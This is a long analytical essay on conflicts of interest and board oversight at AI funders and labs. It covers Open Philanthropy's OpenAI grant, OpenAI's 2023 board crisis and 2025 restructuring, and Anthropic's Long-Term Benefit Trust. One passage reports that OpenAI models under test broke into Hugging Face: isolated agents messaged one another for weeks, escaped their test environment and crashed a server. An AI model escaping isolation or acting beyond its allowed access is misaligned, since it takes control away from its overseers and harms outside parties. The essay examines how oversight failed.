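Open Philanthropy used to publish its staff's relationships with grantees alongside its grants. In August 2017 it generally stopped doing so and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, though investigators still had to disclose relationships to the people who approved each grant. The *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that Open Philanthropy's thinking about what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few online because they had already been discussed in public or were important to the case for a grant.

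The concern about privacy was reasonable, because in a small field a published disclosure can reveal who is dating whom, and applicants for research grants have not agreed to that. But the change also removed outsiders' main way of judging whether Open Philanthropy handled its conflicts well. A commenter on Habryka's draft wrote that they now trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less, because they had to assume that any decision might well be unfairly biased. They added that the funder's usual reasons for publishing less about its grants, such as the complexity of the issues, had little to do with conflicts.

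The same commenter partly defended Open Philanthropy on the grounds that it advised very few donors, who could ask about private details and had a lot of influence over it, much as the owners of a private company do. The Long-Term Future Fund took money from strangers, so in the commenter's view it had duties more like those of a listed company. That defence is weaker now that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of donors and is looking for more, because a new donor who supplies a small part of the money can't monitor the staff as closely as Tuna can.

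A funder can disclose conflicts of interest without naming anyone. For each grant, it could state whether a conflict existed, whether it was financial, family or social, and whether the person with the conflict stepped aside. If even that would identify a couple, the funder could instead publish yearly totals showing how often it chose recusal over disclosure.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

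In March 2017, five months before the change, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) lists the purpose as general support, but according to Open Philanthropy (2017), the case for the grant depended on a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to become extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived early, and wanted a say in how it approached safety.

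The grant page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky headed Open Philanthropy and was about to oversee OpenAI.

The advisers' role may matter more than the shared house. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies most worth working with, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It also consulted them before making the grant. The page doesn't specify whether Amodei and Christiano were among those consulted, or whether anyone recused themselves. It describes the informal relationships between the two organisations as an advantage that would help them communicate. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

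None of this shows that friendship produced the grant. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the larger partnership. Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and safety organisations, and it correctly predicted that OpenAI would become important. Still, Karnofsky could have left the decision to colleagues and the board seat to someone else, and Open Philanthropy could have asked advisers who didn't work at OpenAI for written opinions. A $30 million grant justified taking a few extra weeks for these steps.

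It is still unclear how much influence the board seat gave Open Philanthropy. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter recalled that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was relaxed about offering the seat and didn't seem to be selling it for the money. Another warned that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Someone who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without the grant, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next money sooner. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review after three years, but a forum user who later searched for a published one found nothing.

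The conflict grew after the disclosure. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married, and she joined OpenAI in 2018, where she and her brother Dario both became vice-presidents. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in which employees could hold equity. The Amodeis left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, a competitor, with several colleagues. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. The 2017 page disclosed the engagement and a shared house, but not the financial interest in OpenAI that Karnofsky's household later acquired.

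In an interview after Anthropic's launch, Karnofsky said that he and his wife, Daniela Amodei, owned equity in the company, adding, "I'm as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be with this organization". In 2023, when he took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety standards, a forum user asked how he would handle the conflict. He answered that Amodei had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI equity. He said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that he might limit himself to giving advice without formal powers or decide that he couldn't work on standards at all.

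A charitable pledge reduces a conflict of interest but doesn't end it. The couple would keep the other 20%, and people who plan to give shares away still have reason to want them to be worth more, because they choose which causes receive the money. Recusal would not have worked well either, because rules for AI companies, grants to evaluators and research on AI policy can all affect Anthropic's value. Full recusal would have excluded Karnofsky from most of the work he knew best. He joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, which ended the conflict between working for a funder and his household owning shares in an AI company. The job also makes his interest obvious to anyone who hears his views on AI rules.

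### Two people who gave up their shares

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that later sat on the advisory panel described above. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells safety tools and tests to companies that build or use AI. In 2024 the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers. Critics argued that Hendrycks could profit if the law created demand for Gray Swan's products. That July he announced that he would give up his equity in Gray Swan and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

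Hendrycks gave up his equity after his opponents had already used it against the bill. This ended his direct financial interest but could not undo the suspicion that had formed while he held the stake. It would have been better to divest before the bill's launch.

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in dozens of AI companies, to lead the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. On his appointment, Hogarth agreed to divest his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large, general-purpose AI systems) or safety tools for them. Recusal would not have worked, because the taskforce existed to examine those companies.

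Divestment can be very expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in May 2023 and at $183 billion in September 2025, so anyone who sold its shares at the first date missed most of a very large gain. A strict divestment rule might therefore drive away people who understand the industry. But the size of the possible gain is also the reason to worry about a regulator or grantmaker who keeps the shares.

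### Experiments on disclosure

AI safety funders have published no data on whether disclosure changes their decisions, so the evidence has to come from other fields. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment. Students briefly saw several jars of coins from a distance and guessed the value of the coins in each, earning more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from another student who had examined the jars more closely. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and some of the students they advised knew this.

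| | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser rewarded for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Adviser rewarded for high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Adviser rewarded for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, raising their average advice by $4. The guessers became more sceptical, but only enough to offset about $2.67 of that increase, and they earned less than when they did not know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that some exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected.

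Unlike the students in the jar-of-coins experiment, grant investigators work with the same approvers for years and can damage their reputation by overselling a friend's project. The students also could not refuse the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict avoided it more often when they would have to disclose it. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also punish the adviser. Disclosure may therefore work better in a funder that keeps records and holds staff to account than it did in that experiment with students.

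*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A junior approver whose manager says "the applicant is a friend of mine" may feel the same pressure. The legal team should therefore be the one to tell the approver, who should be able to decide without the investigator present.

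The other result comes from *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a trial at a medical journal. Across roughly 1,500 papers, some reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and others did not. The statements made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings. Reviewing a paper resembles approving a grant more than guessing the value of coins does, and these reviewers were experts. Perhaps they thought the conflicts were harmless, or didn't know how much to adjust for them. An approver who learns only that a conflict exists wouldn't know how much to adjust either, so the funder should also give them a second opinion from someone without the conflict.

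### Matching the remedy to the conflict

Disclosure alone is enough for weak ties that many people in a small field share, such as a job held years ago, a casual friendship or a short collaboration. The approver should receive the disclosure before forming a view, and it should also be public where outside donors or the public rely on the decision. Late disclosure can itself do damage, as when mathematicians who had written problems for the FrontierMath benchmark learned afterwards that OpenAI had paid for it.

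Grantmakers should recuse themselves from applications involving their partners, close relatives, housemates, close friends, current employers or organisations on whose boards they sit. A recused grantmaker can write down what they know about the applicant, including weaknesses, but should not vote, choose their replacement or manage the person who decides. If nobody else on staff understands the subject, the funder can pay an outside reviewer or send the application to another funder. Habryka was right that this takes time the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers didn't have, but a funder as large as Coefficient Giving can do it for the minority of grants that need it.

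Financial stakes are different, because people can get rid of them and because a stake in a large AI company may affect hundreds of decisions. A useful test is how often the owner would have to step aside. An investigator who owns part of a small startup can skip the one grant that concerns it. Someone who owns Anthropic or OpenAI shares and decides on AI grants every week should divest, and a spouse's shares should count as their own. US law similarly bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, with exemptions for small holdings. Officials who have to sell can often defer the capital gains tax.

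Private funders can't offer that tax relief, but staff who intend to give their shares away can transfer them irrevocably to a charity that sells them immediately and lets other people choose the grants. That would turn a pledge like Daniela Amodei's into divestment.

A conflict of interest is harder to resolve when it comes from a spouse's job, because divestment isn't an option. Recusal is enough if the spouse works for one small grantee, but if the spouse runs a leading AI company, the funder should move its employee to work that has little to do with AI, even if the employee has fully disclosed the marriage.

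## Boards that can overrule executives: OpenAI

Rules on recusal and divestment are hardest to apply to a chief executive, who manages the people meant to enforce them and can't step aside from running the organisation. Normally, only the board of directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned to the job four days later. Since then OpenAI has rebuilt its board and given one committee the power to stop the release of an AI model.

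### Choices in composing a board

In many American nonprofits, directors choose their own successors. This stops investors and donors from replacing them, but it also lets a board fill up with people who agree with one another. Directors who owe their seats to a founder or main donor may hesitate to overrule that person.

The number of independent directors matters because boards decide by majority. An independent director doesn't work for the organisation, has no significant financial stake in it and has no close ties to it, and so can vote against the chief executive without risking a salary or a large investment. If independent directors hold only half the seats, they need an insider's vote to win. It also matters who judges independence, since a board that certifies its own members has a reason to judge them leniently.

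Most directors have other jobs and learn most of what they know about the organisation from the executives they oversee. They depend less on those executives if they have their own staff, private meetings with employees and a right to see documents.

Finally, the charter can reserve some decisions for the board, such as selling the business. A right to approve a decision is much stronger than a power to object, because executives must bring their plan to the board and wait. Directors who can only object have to learn of the plan in time.

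### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, including its for-profit arm, and chose its own new members. Three of its six directors worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier that year without being replaced. The outsiders therefore needed an employee's vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

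On 17 November these four removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's removal only shortly before the public did.

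Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed, so the dismissal no longer had majority support on the board.

Many employees had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they were unlikely to go ahead if the staff left. But some employees probably signed because they thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in 2026 that she had seen Altman's return as the best way to stop the organisation from disintegrating.

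*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned after four days and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court ruled otherwise. The board lost because employees and Microsoft could rebuild the company elsewhere, which would have left the directors in charge of an almost empty organisation.

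### Both sides' accounts and the outside review

In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She said the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. McCauley later testified that Altman had spread a "culture of lying" among OpenAI's leaders and had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo.

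Altman has called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. He also apologised for how he had treated a director who he believed was harming OpenAI. Taylor responded to Toner's interview by pointing out that nearly all the staff had wanted Altman back and that an outside review had not found that safety concerns led to the dismissal.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting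 Altman respond.

The summary partly supports both sides. It clears the directors of exceeding their powers and counts against the theory that ideology drove them. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, had blamed the directors' effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left the seat that had come with the 2017 grant. Those ties justified asking questions, but the lawyers found a different cause.

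However, a breakdown in trust can be a safety problem, since a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it about safety reviews. David Schizer, a nonprofit-governance expert, testified for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued the company. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct if it happened, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman, but the jury was not deciding whether the 2023 board had been right to dismiss him.

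Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it was a good reason to publish more than a summary. From the summary, outsiders can't tell which of Altman's statements the lawyers checked or which ones they believed. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

### The 2025 restructuring

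OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, objected. In October 2025 they accepted a different plan. Under this plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

The Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, calculated that a later sale of shares might have reduced this to about 22%. The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, and only that board can decide to give the shares up.

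Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written consent to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell most of the business or other material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or in most cases create other shares that can vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Foundation's rights as holder of the Class N shares

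This list protects the Foundation's control, but it doesn't include choosing a chief executive. If the Foundation wanted to replace Altman, it would have to persuade the company's directors to do it, or replace the directors first.

The directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh its purpose alongside shareholders' interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's company directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity. The coalition's members called this the most important concession, but OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues.

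Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, considered it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

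Investors may soon put more pressure on the arrangement, because OpenAI is planning to list on the stock market, possibly in 2027. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a weakening of the Class N rights, it must give California at least 21 days' notice, which leaves the attorney general time to go to court.

### Nine directors on both boards

Directors who sit on both boards are a weakness in this structure, because as Foundation directors they have to judge decisions they helped make at the company. The coalition named ten Foundation directors in early September 2026, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined days later. Nine of the eleven also sat on the company board.

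| Foundation director | On the company board? | Commercial ties listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Yes, chairs both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
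| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | No, observer | None |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer | Joined after the list appeared |

The California memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company board, but lets that board decide who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so eight of the nine could qualify. If any tie listed in the table disqualified a director, only three would qualify.

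A sensible count would be somewhere in between. A large bank like BNY can buy software from OpenAI without its chief executive depending on OpenAI's success, whereas Taylor's company builds its product on OpenAI's models. When Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). That is a good reason to put them on the company's board, but it doesn't explain why the charity that oversees the company needed them too.

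California also requires dual directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, to ensure they serve the mission and not private interests. The company's own chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers. It would be better if the Foundation chose the trainer.

### Kolter's and Christiano's positions

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. Under the terms set by both states, the chair cannot sit on the company board but can attend all its meetings. He also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about safety.

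This keeps Kolter informed without giving him a duty to the company's shareholders. But he co-founded Gray Swan AI, the safety-testing company whose shares Hendrycks gave up. Gray Swan has tested OpenAI's models, so if Kolter still owns shares, he has a financial interest in a supplier to the company he oversees. The coalition's list leaves out this possible conflict.

Both states wanted a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation board needed at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to "at least one current" Foundation director, which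 could mean someone already on the board in 2025. But the condition was presumably meant to reduce the overlap between the two boards, and a new director does that just as well.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano had joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. According to the Foundation's notice, he joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

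Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced AI models. A footnote to the notice states that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so he won't test OpenAI's competitors for the government while he oversees OpenAI. The notice mentions no recusal at OpenAI, for example when the committee discusses government test results.

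He also led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These ties give him knowledge that few outsiders have, but the committee should ask him to step aside when it chooses evaluators or judges METR's work.

Christiano seems unlikely to defer to OpenAI's executives. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

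### Who decides on a release

The Safety and Security Committee has become more independent of Altman. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, he was one of the four directors who led it and so helped oversee his own decisions. By September he had left, Kolter had become chair, and the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

The 2025 memorandum goes further by letting the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It also requires the company and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions.

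Yet OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, leaves release decisions to the chief executive. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions" and can do so without the group. The committee can review these decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them.

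The two documents are compatible if "final" means final within management. The chief executive would then decide whether the company wants to release a model, and the committee could still stop it. The framework dates from April 2025, six months before the memorandum, which explains why it gives the power of reversal to the board as a whole. The committee's power should prevail, because the memorandum is an agreement with the state, while the framework is OpenAI's own policy, which it can rewrite. But OpenAI hasn't made this clear in its policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers readers to the April 2025 framework for details of how it decides on releases.

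It is less clear whether the committee must approve each release or whether the company can release a model unless the committee objects. OpenAI has not published the contract, which would specify this. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a report on Christiano's appointment, the committee has the final say on new models. Kolter has also referred in testimony to a "final review", which suggests that the committee sees at least the major models before release.

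The committee is vulnerable because it belongs to the Foundation's board, and nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to notify the attorneys general before narrowing the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require them to get California's consent. They could probably also replace the committee's members. A stronger rule would let only directors who are not on the company board appoint or remove committee members.

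### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had never resisted. Neither Kolter nor OpenAI has disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives, but not what would happen if it blocked a release that the company badly wanted.

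OpenAI itself announced the most visible slowdown of 2026. In August it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards for that level. It paused many of the computing jobs involving Astra but let some continue under stricter security.

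On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September after strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Shortly before the release, the coalition noted that OpenAI had not yet updated the framework and was improvising Astra's safeguards. The committee could have insisted that OpenAI finish the new rules before releasing Astra. It may have had good reasons not to, but it hasn't published any.

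A power to halt releases could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because the attack came from models that OpenAI was still training and testing. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a test but said they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming testing three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

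The committee's only known role in these events was in the review that followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. As of 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly.

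If nobody told the committee, it couldn't use its legal authority over OpenAI's development practices when that authority was most needed. Part-time directors can't be expected to notice a server crash and intervene within three days. A better rule would require staff to report any escape from a test environment to the committee's chair within a day, and to keep the test stopped until the committee or someone it trusts approves a restart.

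### What a board needs besides legal authority

The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. This may be the Foundation's own choice, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. Taylor, who chairs the board, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", so he is unlikely to ask for many staff to check the company's safety work.

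Borrowed employees would help with technical questions, but their careers would still depend on the company. The committee also needs its own lawyer and a few people whom the Foundation hires and pays. Employees need a safe way to reach the committee. In October 2026, three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

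Publishing more information would make it harder for a board to neglect its job. In September 2026 the coalition reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the two states. It rated five as met and three as potentially broken, and could only presume that OpenAI had complied with another eight, often because no relevant information was public. OpenAI could resolve some of these doubts by publishing the committee's contract and a dated list of the delays it has requested.

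A board that may have to dismiss a chief executive needs to prepare long before the vote. In 2023 the directors had no permanent replacement ready and gave no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty. They also had no agreement with Microsoft, which could hire the whole staff. They could have commissioned an investigation first and let Altman respond to it, although Toner reasonably feared that he would use the time against them. An outside law firm reporting only to the independent directors might have reduced that risk.

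The committee's power to delay a model is easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, because employees are much less likely to resign over a two-week delay than over the loss of their chief executive. But a long delay could cost employees who own shares a lot of money, and the committee would then need many of them to believe the delay was right.

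## Trustees who appoint directors: Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's directors and can remove them, but are not directors themselves. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the Foundation directors who oversee the company also sit on its board. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, so they gain nothing when its value rises. They also can't give orders to its staff. If they object to a decision, they can advise against it, and if that fails, they have to change the board.

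### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote a version of the trust into its first large investment agreement and worked on it for two years before announcing it in 2023. It justified the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal to people who have no part in it. Shareholders elect directors, can sue them and often pay them in shares, so directors have strong reasons to look after shareholders. The victim of an AI-assisted attack has no comparable power over directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could already weigh the public's interests, but nobody could remove a director for neglecting them.

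The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by Anthropic's outside lawyers, explains that this stock lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

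The number of directors the trust could appoint rose with time and with the money Anthropic raised, and was to reach a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and it wanted a chance to correct mistakes before the trust had its full power. It called the trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate".

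Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks and not to interfere in ordinary business. For example, they were to make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers rather than rush to be first to market.

### Who elects the board since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion before costs. Two months earlier the company had asked its shareholders to give the founders a special voting share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company now has five kinds of stock.

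| Stock | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three | No |
| Class A | Public investors, the founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
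| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust and the founders have power over different board seats, so their powers can't be added together. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, notes that the founders' majority of the general vote doesn't let them elect the whole board. But the listing strengthened the founders. Investors in preferred shares used to elect one director of their own, and that seat now goes to the general vote, which the founders control.

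Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share keeps its 50.1% however much new stock Anthropic issues. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave.

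The founders own far less of Anthropic than they control. Lichtenberg's figures of about 240 million shares each imply that the seven together hold roughly a tenth of the company. Each can give away 98% of those shares and keep a say in the controlling vote. If they all did, they would control the general vote with about 0.2% of the company. This helps with the founders' charitable pledges, since they can give money away without losing influence, but it also means that their voting power is a poor guide to how much they have at stake.

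One of the trust's four seats has an extra condition. If the board's nominating committee refuses the trustees' choice for that seat, it can send the matter to a vote of employees. The founders can't vote because they have no Class E shares. Employees lose these shares if they join a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The membership of the nominating committee is a weakness. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power gives Anthropic this status, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Amodei is Anthropic's president, board chair and co-founder. The trust's power therefore makes it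 legally possible for an executive to help reject a director the trust has chosen. She should recuse herself whenever the committee considers one of the trustees' choices.

### Who can change or dissolve the trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree most changes to the trust with either the board or the other shareholders. But a "failsafe" also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's reason was that people rarely get such an unusual structure right on the first try. The required majority would rise as the trust grew more powerful. The company didn't publish the percentages, so for years nobody outside it could tell how easily shareholders could use the failsafe to get rid of the trust.

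Six weeks before the listing, the LessWrong user loops examined the charter Anthropic had adopted in September. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explained that converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

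Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker described changing the structure as very difficult because it requires substantial agreement from several parties. Both can be right, since even popular founders might struggle to persuade thousands of employees to weaken a safety body. Employees would then decide the outcome, as they did in practice at OpenAI in 2023.

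Amazon and Google are less of a threat to the trust than their holdings suggest. Zinner reports that the prospectus lists their stakes as 14.6% and 13.4%, but they hold Class N stock, which carries no general vote.

To judge the failsafe, a reader would need to know what majority the trust agreement currently requires and whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards it. If, hypothetically, the agreement required three-quarters of the general vote and counted the founders' share, the founders would need only about half of the Class A votes to succeed.

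The trust agreement is now public. Rijo lists it and the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the October filing, and the charter and bylaws as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends. The charter that loops studied mentioned a voting agreement with the trust as a party, and loops worried that it might oblige the trustees to choose particular directors. Rijo's list contains a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Such contracts usually end when a company goes public, so the worry may no longer apply.

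### A worked example: stopping a release

Suppose Anthropic's executives plan to release a new model and the founders support them, but the trustees think it is too dangerous.

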